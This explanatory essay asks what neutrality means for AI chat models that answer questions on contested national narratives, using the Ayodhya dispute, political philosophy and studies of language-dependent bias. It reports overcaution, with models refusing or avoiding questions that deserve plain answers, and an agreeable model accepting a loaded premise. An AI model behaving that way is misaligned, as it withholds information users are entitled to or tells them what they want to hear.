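# Whose neutrality counts when an AI model serves a country with contested national narratives

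## What is a contested national narrative, and how does a model come to take a side?

A contested national narrative is an account of a country's history, religion or borders that its institutions or communities dispute. Most countries have several. People used to encounter these accounts mainly in schoolbooks, newspapers, court rulings and places of worship, and now also encounter them in chat models, which are AI programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer typed questions in prose. The developer is the company or body that trains a model and sets its default behaviour. It often works far from the deployment country, which is the country whose residents use the model. When a resident asks about a disputed shrine or border, any response counts as a reply, including a refusal to answer.

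Whether that reply can be neutral depends on what people disagree about, and one dispute usually contains several disagreements. The conflict over a plot of about 1,500 square yards in Ayodhya, a town in the north Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, is a useful example because judges heard so much of the evidence.

### The Ayodhya site

Many Hindus regard the plot as the birthplace of Ram, an incarnation of the god Vishnu. In the sixteenth century the Mughal emperor Babur or one of his commanders built a mosque there, the Babri Masjid. After riots in 1856–57 the colonial government put up a wall, and Muslims prayed inside it while Hindus prayed in the outer courtyard. On the night of 22 December 1949 fifty or sixty people broke in and placed idols of Ram under the central dome. The authorities took control of the building and Muslims lost access to it. On 6 December 1992 a crowd of Hindu nationalist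 activists tore the mosque down, and some 2,000 or more people died in the demolition and the riots that followed.

In 2003 the Allahabad High Court, which was hearing the rival claims to the land, ordered the Archaeological Survey of India (ASI), a government agency, to excavate. The ASI reported a massive structure directly beneath the mosque, with a wall about 50 metres long and 50 exposed pillar bases. It also reported a small circular brick shrine with a water chute, which it dated to about the tenth century. It concluded that the remains, taken together, had features distinctive of north Indian temples. The court also wanted to know whether anyone had demolished a temple to make way for the mosque, but the ASI gave no finding on that.

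The High Court divided the land three ways in 2010. In *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs Versus Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), five judges of the Supreme Court of India unanimously overturned that division. They accepted that the mosque was not built on vacant ground. They held that the structure underneath dated from the twelfth century and, by the civil standard of "more likely than not", was of Hindu religious origin. They also noted that the Archaeological Survey of India (ASI) had made no specific finding that the structure was a temple to Ram. About four centuries separated the structure from the mosque, and the judges found no evidence of what happened in between, why the structure fell, or whether anyone had demolished it to build the mosque.

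For that reason the judges decided ownership on evidence of possession and worship, not on archaeology. Hindus had held the outer courtyard without interruption. Both communities had claims to the inner one, but the Muslim parties had produced no evidence that they held it exclusively before 1857. The Court found the Hindu claim to the whole site stronger and ordered the central government to pass the land to a trust that could build a temple. It also held that Muslims had been ousted unlawfully in 1949 and called the mosque's destruction in 1992 an "egregious violation of the rule of law". It awarded five acres elsewhere for a new mosque to the Sunni Central Waqf Board, which had sued on behalf of the Muslim community.

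Even a careful reader of the judgment can come away with two versions of what the mosque's builders reused. In their caveats on the excavation, the judges wrote that the mosque had used the foundation *and material* of the older structure. About three hundred pages later, they wrote that the ASI had not concluded that the builders reused anything beyond the foundation.

The state government of Uttar Pradesh had stayed out of the litigation, telling the court that it had no interest in the property. Sen (2019), in a briefing for a Singapore research institute, reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi called the judgment a "golden chapter in India's judicial history". Sen also noted that most parties, including the opposition Congress, accepted the verdict and favoured a temple. Priests consecrated the temple in January 2024.

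Scholars have argued most over the excavation. *Was there a temple under the Babri Masjid*, by archaeologists who watched much of the dig, accuses the ASI of presuming it would find a temple and selectively altering evidence to fit. *The ASI Report* (2003), a review in the Indian news magazine Frontline, pointed to a strong Buddhist presence in the area. *Bureaucratic Archaeology*, a book extract published by The Polis Project, calls the excavation the most unusual in the agency's 142-year history because a court had ordered archaeologists to look for a temple under a mosque.

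Some of these objections are stronger than others. Two judicial officers oversaw the dig, the parties could watch it, and in the Supreme Court counsel for the Muslim side did not press the charge of bias. Several of that side's own expert witnesses accepted that older structures lay underneath. One of them, Supriya Verma, rejected the ASI's interpretation, but said the finds could have come from a palace or from a Buddhist, Jain or Islamic building. The judges also thought the ASI had overreached in places. It had labelled a badly mutilated sculpture a "divine couple" based on a waist, a thigh and a foot, and the judges said this was beyond the stretch of imagination.

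In an older dispute over texts, four scholars reported in 1991 that no text showed anyone venerating a particular spot in Ayodhya as Ram's birthplace before the eighteenth century, and that there were no grounds for thinking a temple lay under the mosque. The Court gave their report little weight because it predated the excavation. That is a fair reason to discount the second claim but a much weaker reason to discount the first, since pillar bases cannot show what people believed about a birthplace.

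Some on the Hindu side go further than the ASI did. The blog Bharata Bharati quotes B. R. Mani, who led the excavation, as saying that one wall on top of another shows demolition and reconstruction. The Supreme Court did not draw that inference. It reasoned that ruins under a building do not show that someone destroyed the earlier building to put up the later one.

Community groups also dispute the result. A petition from the Muslim side, *M. Siddiq (D) Thr. Lrs. Versus Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), sought review of the judgment, but the Court dismissed the review petitions that December. According to Frontline, most supporters took the lack of street protests as proof of the ruling's legitimacy, while several critics saw a chilling message to minorities about what equality would mean in practice.

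### Four kinds of question

The Ayodhya dispute involves at least four questions that call for different kinds of answers, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating them as a single argument.

| Kind of question | Example from Ayodhya | Where the answer stands | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established fact | Did a mosque stand on the site until 1992? | Yes | Very little |
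| Legal status | Who is entitled to the land? | A trust, under the 2019 decree | A later ruling or statute |
| Historical interpretation | What was the older building, and how did it end? | Probably a Hindu religious building, in the Court's view; nobody has shown how it ended | New evidence or better argument |
| Moral judgment | Was the outcome just? | People disagree | Persuasion, perhaps |

A fact counts as established when the evidence leaves no serious alternative, even if some people object. The Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order that claimed the right to manage the site, pleaded that the building had always been a temple and never a mosque, but the Court held that the mosque's existence was beyond contest. People will sometimes disagree about whether the evidence for a fact meets this standard.

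The questions also depend on one another. The president of the All India Shia Conference, a Muslim defendant, told the High Court that he would drop his opposition if the evidence proved unequivocally that the builders had demolished a temple. His moral position depended on the answer to a historical question. The Supreme Court made the legal question independent of the historical one by holding that courts today cannot remedy what Mughal rulers did to Hindu places of worship. On that view, even proof of a demolition in 1528 would not have decided who owns the land.

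Courts, government and civil society each have a reasonable claim to authority over different rows of the table. A court's claim is strongest on legal status and weaker on history, as the judges admitted when they warned of the dangers of interpreting the past without the methods of historians. A court must also reach a decision using whatever evidence the parties bring, even where a historian could say that nobody knows.

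An elected government can state the official position, decide what the nation commemorates and propose new laws, but winning an election is not evidence about historical facts, such as what stood on a hill in the twelfth century.

Civil society includes groups that claim authority on different grounds. Historians and archaeologists claim authority over interpretation because of their methods. Religious communities claim it over what a place means to them, and they are hard to overrule on that. One of the five judges added separate reasons on whether the site was Ram's birthplace *according to the faith and belief* of Hindu devotees. Evidence of worship can answer that question, because it is about what devotees believe and not about whether a birth took place there.

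In practice the claims overlap. The ASI is a government agency, it dug on a court's orders, and it used scholarly methods, so all three claimants can cite its report as partly their own.

Suppose someone asks a chat model whether Babur's men demolished a temple to build the mosque. A plain "yes" adopts the Hindu parties' account, while a plain "no" adopts the view of S U Khan, one of the three High Court judges. The reply "The Supreme Court awarded the site to the Hindu side" is true, but it answers the legal question instead of the historical one, and many readers will take it as a yes. The name the model uses for the building can also suggest a side. It has to choose between "Babri Masjid", "Ram Janmabhoomi" (Ram's birthplace) and "disputed structure", which the judges often used.

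### Where an answer gets its shape

People can push a model's paragraph on Ayodhya one way or another at five main points in the process that produces it, even though nobody at the developer writes it directly.

The first is the training text. A model learns to predict the next fragment of a word across an enormous body of web pages, books and reference works, so what it produces about a subject reflects what people wrote about it, and how often. News stories saying that the Court ruled for the temple almost certainly outnumber discussions of the caveats in its judgment, which is more than 900 pages long. Anyone who publishes in bulk has some influence at this point, including governments, political parties and religious organisations. Website owners also have some, because they can allow or block the developer's collecting software. The developer has the most influence, because it chooses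 which sources to keep and how heavily to weight them.

After this stage, a model will continue a text in almost any voice. To make it an assistant, the developer trains it further on preferred answers. Typically, human raters compare two replies to the same question, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chat model until its replies score well. Increasingly, other AI models rate the replies using written guidelines. During this training, a model picks up the habit of giving a verdict, laying out both sides or refusing. Whoever writes the guidelines and picks the raters has most of the control, though raters bring their own sense of what sounds fair. A rater who has never heard of Ayodhya may well prefer the reply that cites a supreme court. Governments have noticed that values enter this way. The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* describes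 competing powers embedding their own values in AI, and authoritarian governments arguing that their societies should not have to accept Western ones.

Standing instructions are much easier to change. They are text the model receives before the user types anything, written by the developer and often also by the business whose product runs on the model. A line such as "use official place names" or "give no opinion on religious disputes" takes minutes to add and applies to every conversation from then on. A government that wants a quick change would sensibly ask for a line like this. Some developers publish these instructions, but users often cannot see them.

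Many models also search the web and work from the pages they retrieve, and for Ayodhya the choice of page matters a great deal. Bharata Bharati states that the ASI established the fact of a temple under the mosque, which is firmer than the Court's "balance of probabilities", while *Was there a temple under the Babri Masjid* accuses the ASI of altering evidence. Search companies influence which pages a model retrieves through their rankings, and site owners do so through what they publish. A state that can order a page blocked can also influence retrieval.

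Filters come last. They are separate programs that check the user's question before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and they range from word lists to trained classifiers. A filter can block a sentence or replace it with a stock refusal, but it cannot make an account of 1528 more accurate. The developer usually sets the filters, sometimes together with the company hosting the model, and sometimes because a regulator requires them.

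Users also shape answers by how they word their questions. The question "Why did Babur destroy the temple?" assumes that he did, and a model trained to be agreeable may accept that assumption.

It is hard to tell from outside which of these produced a given sentence. A bland reply about Ayodhya could come from raters who preferred bland answers, from a recently added instruction, or from a search that happened to return a cautious page. A critic who finds a slanted answer therefore still does not know who slanted it or whether anyone meant to.

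### One answer in one voice

Slant is an old problem in reference works, and it is common in search engines and encyclopedias. A traditional search engine returns a list of results. Its ranking may favour one side, but the reader can see when, for example, a blog and archaeologists disagree, and can choose between them. Wikipedia offers a single text, as a chat model does, but it keeps a public record of every edit and a page where editors argue about wording. A reader who suspects bias can see when a phrase changed and which account changed it.

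A chat model usually gives one answer in its own voice, with the disagreement resolved or smoothed over. This differs less from search than it used to, since many models now link to web pages and search engines now put AI summaries above their lists. Links help a reader check a claim, but they don't show why the model chose those pages or what it would have written without them. The answer also varies with the user's phrasing and from one attempt to the next, and the developer can change the model overnight. A reader who finds a bad sentence about Ayodhya in Wikipedia can look up when it was added and edit it, but a chat reply has no such public record or way for readers to correct it.

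## What can "neutral" mean when the parties disagree?

When a developer gives everyone the same answer about Ayodhya, a minister may demand a change to it and a historian may object to the change. Each of the three will want to call their own position neutral, but they may well be using the word in different senses. At least six senses are in use, and sensible people defend each of them.

### Six meanings

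The easiest kind of neutrality to state is equal space, where each side gets the same number of words or minutes, or the same degree of scrutiny. Organisers of election debates work this way. Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, argued similarly that a critical BBC film about Donald Trump called for an equally aggressive one about Kamala Harris. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* dismisses this as a bizarre idea of equivalence. Much of the appeal of equal space is that anyone can check it by counting. But it fails when one side has far less evidence to offer, and someone still has to decide what the sides are. The Ayodhya excavation, for example, has more than two rival readings, so a reply in two equal halves has to group all but one of them as "the other side".

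Neutrality can mean weighting accounts in proportion to their evidence, so that the better-supported one gets more room and firmer wording. Encyclopedia editors and science journalists mostly aim for this. Somebody has to weigh the evidence, though, and in a national dispute the obvious candidates are often already involved. At Ayodhya, the excavators worked for the government, and one of their critics testified for the Muslim side. Evidence alone also cannot settle moral questions, such as whether the 2019 outcome was just.

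Others would weight accounts by local opinion, so that a view held by 70% of residents gets roughly 70% of the answer. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who later became one of its critics, comes close to this when he complains that editors who talk about "false balance" are picking winners regardless of how views are spread in the general population. His complaint has some force when people disagree about values, but on a factual question the majority can be wrong. There is also no natural size for a "local" area, and a group that is a small minority nationally may be nearly everyone in one district. In a border dispute, deciding whose residents to count means taking a side.

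Attribution without endorsement avoids the weighing and reports who holds which view, using phrases such as "the ASI concluded" and "the petitioners argued". News agencies depend on it. But it makes settled facts look like opinions, as in "according to the Court, a mosque stood on the site until 1992". A writer can also mislead with accurate attributions alone. Wikipedia's NPOV ("neutral point of view") dispute page lists several ways to do this, including leaving facts out, giving one view undue space and choosing a title that implies a verdict.

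Many judges and civil servants stay neutral by keeping silent, and a model can do the same by refusing to answer. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, describe standing instructions that tell a model to avoid subjective political questions, and give Anthropic's as an example. They also point out that a refusal can keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A model that answers questions about one community's shrine but refuses them about another's is biased, even if each refusal looks neutral by itself.

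Finally, a developer may treat compliance with local law as neutrality. This definition suits companies that need a government's permission to operate. Online map services do something similar when they draw Kashmir's borders differently for users in India than for users elsewhere. The developer can fairly argue that it has no mandate to overrule a legislature, but one party to the dispute may have written the law. And when two countries claim the same territory, a company that follows both countries' laws will tell people on either side of the border contradictory things.

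### An invented country

Suppose 70% of a country's residents believe account A of how the country began, and 30% believe account B. Nine in ten specialists favour B, but the law forbids anyone to state it. A resident asks a chat model what happened, and the developer measures neutrality by the share of the reply given to each account.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|
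| Equal space | 50% | 50% |
| Weight by local opinion | 70% | 30% |
| Weight by evidence | 10% | 90% |
| Compliance with local law | 100% | 0% |
| Attribution without endorsement | Any | Any |
| Silence | None | None |

A's share can only be one number, so a reply can satisfy at most one of the first four rows. Averaging the four figures for A doesn't help, because the mean, 57.5%, matches none of them and is 47.5 points away from the evidence figure.

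Attributing each view to the people who hold it doesn't determine how much of an answer each view gets, so a developer can combine attribution with any split the law allows. The model may be allowed to write "most specialists hold B" if the statute only forbids people to assert B, but not if it forbids them even to repeat it.

Silence treats both accounts equally by including neither, and it cannot break a law against stating B. It therefore meets two of the other standards, which may be why it appeals to cautious companies. But the resident does not learn what the specialists or the neighbours think.

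Under the approach in the evidence row, a view held by nine out of ten specialists need not get nine-tenths of the words. If the case for B were overwhelming, a good teacher might state it in one sentence and spend the rest of the lesson on why so many people believe A. "Weight" can refer to length, prominence or confidence, so a developer that promises "due weight" should explain which it means.

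If residents and specialists were both evenly split and there were no statute, the first three rows would all give 50/50. Developers can therefore use a vague idea of neutrality for a long time, until they face a question on which public opinion, expert opinion and the law differ.

### Aim, effect and justification

Political philosophers have spent decades on the related question of whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Alan Patten's 2012 article *Liberal Neutrality* separates three stages of a state's decision: its intentions, the policy it adopts, and the policy's effects. Neutrality can apply at any of these stages.

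Neutrality of aim rules out policies that the state adopts with the aim of making one way of life more or less successful. Neutrality of justification rules out policies whose basic rationale is a judgment about how valuable a way of life is. Neutrality of effect is much more demanding because it rules out any policy that leaves one way of life more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, unless the state offsets the difference. "Successful" might mean that more people adopt that way of life or that its followers find it easier to live by.

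The American philosopher John Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his own theory but gave up on neutrality of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on conflicting standards in responsible AI, quotes him as calling neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible", since educational institutions inevitably tilt the social climate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, most defenders of neutrality likewise mention it only to put it aside, though the philosopher Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly.

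Patten thinks that neutrality of aim and justification lets too much through. Legislators with no view on which religion is true could establish the majority's church because they expect this to make the state more effective. Their aim and reasons would be neutral, yet the state would have an official religion. Neutrality of effect, by contrast, rules out almost every policy. Even basic liberties put boring and unpopular ways of living at a disadvantage, because people are free to leave them.

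Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), used a strict definition under which a party is neutral only if it helps or hinders both sides equally, and does so because the effect is equal. Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010) discusses two examples. In the first, two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. If he stays out of it or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Raz accepted that the father is neutral and concluded that neutrality can be unfair. In the second, Uruguay had no dealings with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war. Suppose it could have supplied a commodity that only one of them lacked. If withholding it hindered that country, Uruguay had to trade to remain neutral, but most people would say that a neutral country must not start supplying one side in the middle of a war.

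The answer depends on the baseline, and according to an argument Iwasa takes from Raz, there is no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what the warring parties could rationally expect from outsiders. Iwasa answers that rational people in the same position can expect different things. That seems right for wars, and probably for chat models too, since people have had only a few years to form expectations of them.

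Each of these ideas would ask something different of a model:

- *Aim* would ask the developer not to set out to help either account. Nobody can check this by reading the replies; it takes training guidelines and internal messages. A model that picked up a lopsided story from lopsided web pages would pass.
- *Justification* would ask that the developer's reasons for its rules not rest on a belief that one community's way of life is better. "We follow local law so that residents can keep using the service" passes, even where the result is 100/0. It has the same structure as Patten's established church.
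- *Effect* would ask that conversations with the model leave neither account better off. Researchers could survey people before and after, but they would need a baseline. If the baseline is whatever people believed beforehand, the model must leave misinformed people misinformed.

Patten himself proposes *neutrality of treatment*, under which the state accommodates rival ways of life equally, whatever the results. He imagines a council that opens a field to any team sport. Many softball players use it, but there are too few cricket fans to form a team. The council has still treated both groups alike. For a model, this would mean applying the same rules to each community. If it writes "believers hold that" about one religion's sacred site, it should write the same about another's. Outsiders can check this with a paired-prompt test, which changes one thing in a question, such as the religion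 named, and compares the answers.

These philosophers were writing about ways of life, whereas the date of a wall is a question of fact. A developer can report that a wall dates from the twelfth century without judging how anyone should live, so weighting factual claims by evidence is compatible with neutrality of justification. But it will often violate neutrality of effect, because the date matters more to some communities than to others.

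### Wikipedia and the BBC

Wikipedia's editors and the BBC's journalists have to apply a standard of neutrality every day, and both have had to deal with false balance, which means presenting a weak view as a serious rival to a strong one.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy originally called for text that both supporters and opponents of an idea could accept. Because some ideologues would accept nothing but their own version, the text only had to be agreeable to "essentially rational people". This is close to attribution without endorsement. The policy now also requires editors to give views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, explicitly not their popularity with the public, and warns against giving fringe views "equal validity".

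The two parts can conflict. The NPOV dispute page tells editors who face a significant number of dissenters to present the dispute fairly, however wrong they think the dissenters are. The rule on weight lets an editor reduce the same dissenters' view to one line. Sanger argues that Wikipedia now allows, or even requires, taking sides on hotly debated issues while calling the result neutral. He is right that the standard has changed, and a believer in a fringe theory is unlikely to accept a one-line mention as fair. But in the invented country, his alternative would give most of the article to the account that nine in ten specialists reject.

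The BBC uses the term "due impartiality", and its *Guidance* defines "due" as adequate and appropriate to the output, given the subject, the audience's likely expectations and any signposting. News has to meet the highest standard. Under the current guidelines, the BBC does not require equal weight for all views, tells its staff to avoid false equivalence, and lets them make evidence-based judgments. In an earlier edition, it cautioned that leaving out an important perspective could make it seem less impartial.

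That earlier edition said minority views need not get the same weight as the "prevailing consensus", but did not specify whose consensus. The current wording does not require staff to give similar treatment to minority views *or* to views with less evidence. In the invented country, an editor could therefore play down either B, the minority view, or A, which has less evidence behind it. An experienced editor will usually know which was meant, but a developer that copied the sentence into a model's guidelines would leave it largely unclear which view the model could play down.

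According to the BBC's *Changes to the Editorial Guidelines following consultation* (2025), the BBC published these guidelines on 24 June 2025. They came into effect that September. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported that impartiality now comes before accuracy. It also reported that the impartiality rules, which used to concentrate on politics and public policy, now cover "controversial issues" more widely, including matters of substantive debate in a particular area or community. These would include a dispute over a local shrine.

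The BBC's standard is hard to apply to chat models. A broadcaster knows whether it is making a news bulletin or a comedy, and roughly who will be watching. A question to a chat model about Ayodhya could come from a pilgrim, a lawyer or a fourteen-year-old doing homework, and the model usually has no way to distinguish them, so "what the audience is likely to expect" gives it little guidance.

### Fisher and colleagues on approximating neutrality

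Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Their philosophical reason is that every response takes some position, because a moderate view is still a political view, inaction favours whoever is stronger, and neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance. They add that no one could verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Their technical reasons are that training text and human ratings carry people's biases, and that replies vary between attempts, so even a model that is neutral on average could give a particular user a slanted answer.

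Patten has a good reply to the point about tolerance. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, which people adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. His reason is fairness. Neutrality can then give way to weightier considerations, and it need not extend to views that would deny others the same fair opportunity. On this account, resting on values doesn't discredit a developer's neutrality, but the developer should be open about them.

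Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they cite Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa reads the same book by Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. At least one of these readings is incomplete, and the baseline problem favours Iwasa's, since it is hard to measure how close something is to neutral when nobody can identify the neutral point. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because people can often agree that one reply is more slanted than another without agreeing on what a perfectly neutral reply would look like.

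The paper offers eight techniques. Four apply to a single reply, three to a model's overall behaviour and one to the whole market.

| Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users go without information they may need |
| Avoidance | The model offers related facts but no answer | It can confuse people, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
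| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | Long replies, false balance, and arguments over what is "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the bias | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Users get consistent answers whoever and wherever they are | No tailoring to the person |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | It reinforces what people already think |
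| System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | Users can be swayed even when they know |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different biases compete | Contradictory answers, and some unsafe models |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are near opposites, so a developer has to choose between them, and that choice is a small version of the argument over localization. None of the eight techniques weights views by evidence. Reasonable pluralism comes closest, but it depends entirely on the meaning of "reasonable", which, as the paper notes, Rawls left vague on purpose. In the invented country, the technique would probably require the model to include both A and B but would not specify how much of each.

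Iwasa imagines a state choosing how much of a good to supply when one citizen wants −4 units and another wants 6. Supplying 1 unit is equally far from what each wants, but if a third citizen wants exactly 1, that amount favours the third. The state could get closer to neutrality by supplying 1,000 units, which is almost equally far, in proportion, from what all three want, but none of them wants 1,000. Fisher and colleagues formally define avoidance as a reply that is more than a set distance from the one the user would prefer. Avoidance is neutral for much the same reason as supplying 1,000 units, and it may leave users about as dissatisfied.

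The researchers also tested models in early 2025, using mostly American questions. On 3,000 prompts about political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o set out several views 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without flagging it in about 21% of its replies, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. On statements drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, which the researchers thought deserved a plain answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead offered a range of views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time.

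All four models are now out of date, and the scoring was rough. GPT-4o classified the replies, including its own, and a human check of 15 replies per dataset found 75% agreement. The comparison of techniques is rougher still, since it consists of ticks and crosses based on the researchers' judgment. *Embracing Contradiction* credits refusal with "100% safety scores", but in the original, refusal only gets a tick for safety. The 100% figure is the share of harmful questions that GPT-4o refused.

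Their most practical suggestion is probably a "political nutrition label" describing a model's leanings, with separate labels for different countries and languages. They leave open who should write the labels, and in a country with a contested national narrative, people would fight over those too.

### The Ayodhya question, six ways

Suppose again that someone asks whether Babur's men demolished a temple to build the mosque.

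If the model gave "yes" and "no" equal space, with a paragraph each, it would misrepresent what is known, because the best-supported answer is that nobody has shown what happened to the older building.

Weighting by evidence comes closest to that answer. The model would give the Court's cautious view of the older building, say that nobody knows how it ended, and mention that some archaeologists reject the ASI's reading of the remains.

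The developer would need a poll to weight by local opinion, and would have to decide whether to ask the town, the state or all of India. Counting every Hindu as a "yes" would be an unreliable shortcut, because a Hindu can believe that Ram was born on the spot and have no view about what Babur's men did there.

A reply that attributed each view would list what the ASI reported, what the judges held and what the critics objected to. Writing that the ASI *found* something and the critics *claimed* something would tilt the reply even if every statement were true. So would putting the Court last, because readers tend to look for a conclusion there.

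A refusal would send the user elsewhere, most likely to a news story reporting that the Court had ruled for the temple.

The 2019 judgment gives little help because it settled who owned the land but not the history. A model that answered "yes" out of respect for the Court would therefore go further than the Court did.

A developer could reasonably combine two of these approaches by stating plainly what the evidence supports and attributing other claims to the people who make them. Some users would still hear a verdict, because "nobody has shown this" can sound like "no" to someone who grew up with the story that Babur's men tore down Ram's temple.

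## Do models answer differently by language and by country?

Developers usually release the same model in every country. Researchers have used two main methods to test whether a model answers disputed questions consistently. Some ask it the same question in several languages, while others keep to one language and change the country named in the question. Both methods have found differences, and the language tests also suggest a likely cause.

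### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, compared three models (OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) across an unusually wide range of 112 languages. The test used ten pairs of statements about Russia's war in Ukraine, each with one statement leaning towards Russia and one towards Ukraine. One pair, for example, was about whether Russia's historical ties or Ukraine's recognised borders give a legitimate claim to Crimea. Each model rated its agreement with all twenty statements ten times in each language, for 67,200 ratings in total across the three models. Nothing in the prompts except the language hinted at where the user lived.

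For each language, Chupilkin subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The resulting balance score runs from −100 to 100. A model that averaged 15 on the pro-Russian statements and 85 on the pro-Ukrainian ones would score −70, and one that agreed equally with both sets would score 0.

The three models' combined score favoured Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but by very different amounts. It was −70.49 in Ukrainian and −44.97 in Russian. It was −53.87 in Swedish and −42.72 in Mandarin, so the models favoured Ukraine slightly less in Mandarin than in Russian. The score closest to zero was −27.31, in Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic.

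Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared the results with what its people and government think of the war. In the table, a correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation with a Russia-leaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 |
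| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes, 2022–23 | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.707 |

Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share about a third of their variation for public opinion, 15% for UN votes and half for aid. All three models showed the pattern, and it held when Chupilkin removed any one pair of statements. Counting countries with identical official languages only once made the correlations slightly stronger.

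The study is limited because Chupilkin chose the statements and did not register the design in advance. Software translated the statements and checked the translations, so a statement may be blunter in one language than another. The labels "pro-Russian" and "pro-Ukrainian" describe which way a statement leans, not whether it is true, so the scores cannot show which language gets more accurate answers.

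Poor comprehension could also explain part of the pattern. A model that processes Sango poorly may give middling ratings to everything, which pulls the score towards zero and looks like sympathy for Russia. The Maldives and Laos, whose languages have little text online, also rank near that end. This explanation doesn't fit Russian or Mandarin, which the models handle well.

### How state media gets into an answer

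Chupilkin suspects that wartime messaging entered the models' training text, but did not trace it there. Waight, Yang and colleagues went much further in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They argue that when a government controls the media, its wording ends up in training data and makes a model's answers in that country's language friendlier to those in power. The paper combines six studies, five of them about China, and they accept that none is decisive alone.

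They began with CulturaX, an open collection of web pages like those developers train on, because commercial developers do not publish their training text. They compared its nearly 190 million Chinese documents with two sets of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared enough wording to count as a match. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

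Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would miss most of the copied text. Matches also outnumbered text copied from Chinese Wikipedia by a large ratio, 12 to 1, when the researchers searched for both in the same way. They also report a ratio of 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because it counts only pages hosted on Chinese Wikipedia itself.

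To test whether commercial models had been trained on this material, the researchers collected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and asked it to continue. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models' training data included the text, but it doesn't show that the text affected their political answers.

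For that, the researchers had to change a model's training. They used Llama 2 13b, a Meta model with freely downloadable weights that had been trained on very little Chinese. They further trained separate copies on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After the same English chat training, each copy answered 144 questions about China. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect.

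When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The training also affected answers to questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less so in Korean, roughly in line with how much of the writing system each shares with simplified Chinese.

This experiment is the causal evidence about training text, since the researchers controlled what text the model was trained on. It may well exaggerate the effect in commercial models, because text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and the researchers added the state news after nearly everything else. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles their training.

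The next two studies put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each was originally in. For GPT-3.5, nine research assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% when the question was not about China. With an AI model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Real questions from ChatGPT users and from Chinese question-and-answer sites produced the same pattern. Since only the language of the question changed, the language caused the difference. State media may be the reason, but this remains an inference, because Chinese web pages might be more favourable to China even without state involvement.

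Finally, the researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was friendlier to the government than the English one. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally friendly, or the local-language ones were slightly more critical. This result is correlational, and countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways. The researchers also asked about the United States and China, which ruled out the possibility that these languages produce warmer answers about everything.

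All the models in the original paper are out of date, so the researchers repeated several of the studies. *Model Audit*, a page on their companion website, reports that nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, all gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, on the same site, finds the link with press freedom in newer models too. These reruns leave out any question that a model refused in either language. This matters more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that refused about a third of the questions in the cross-national test, than for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5%.

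According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models also complete more of the state-media phrases. The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write longer replies.

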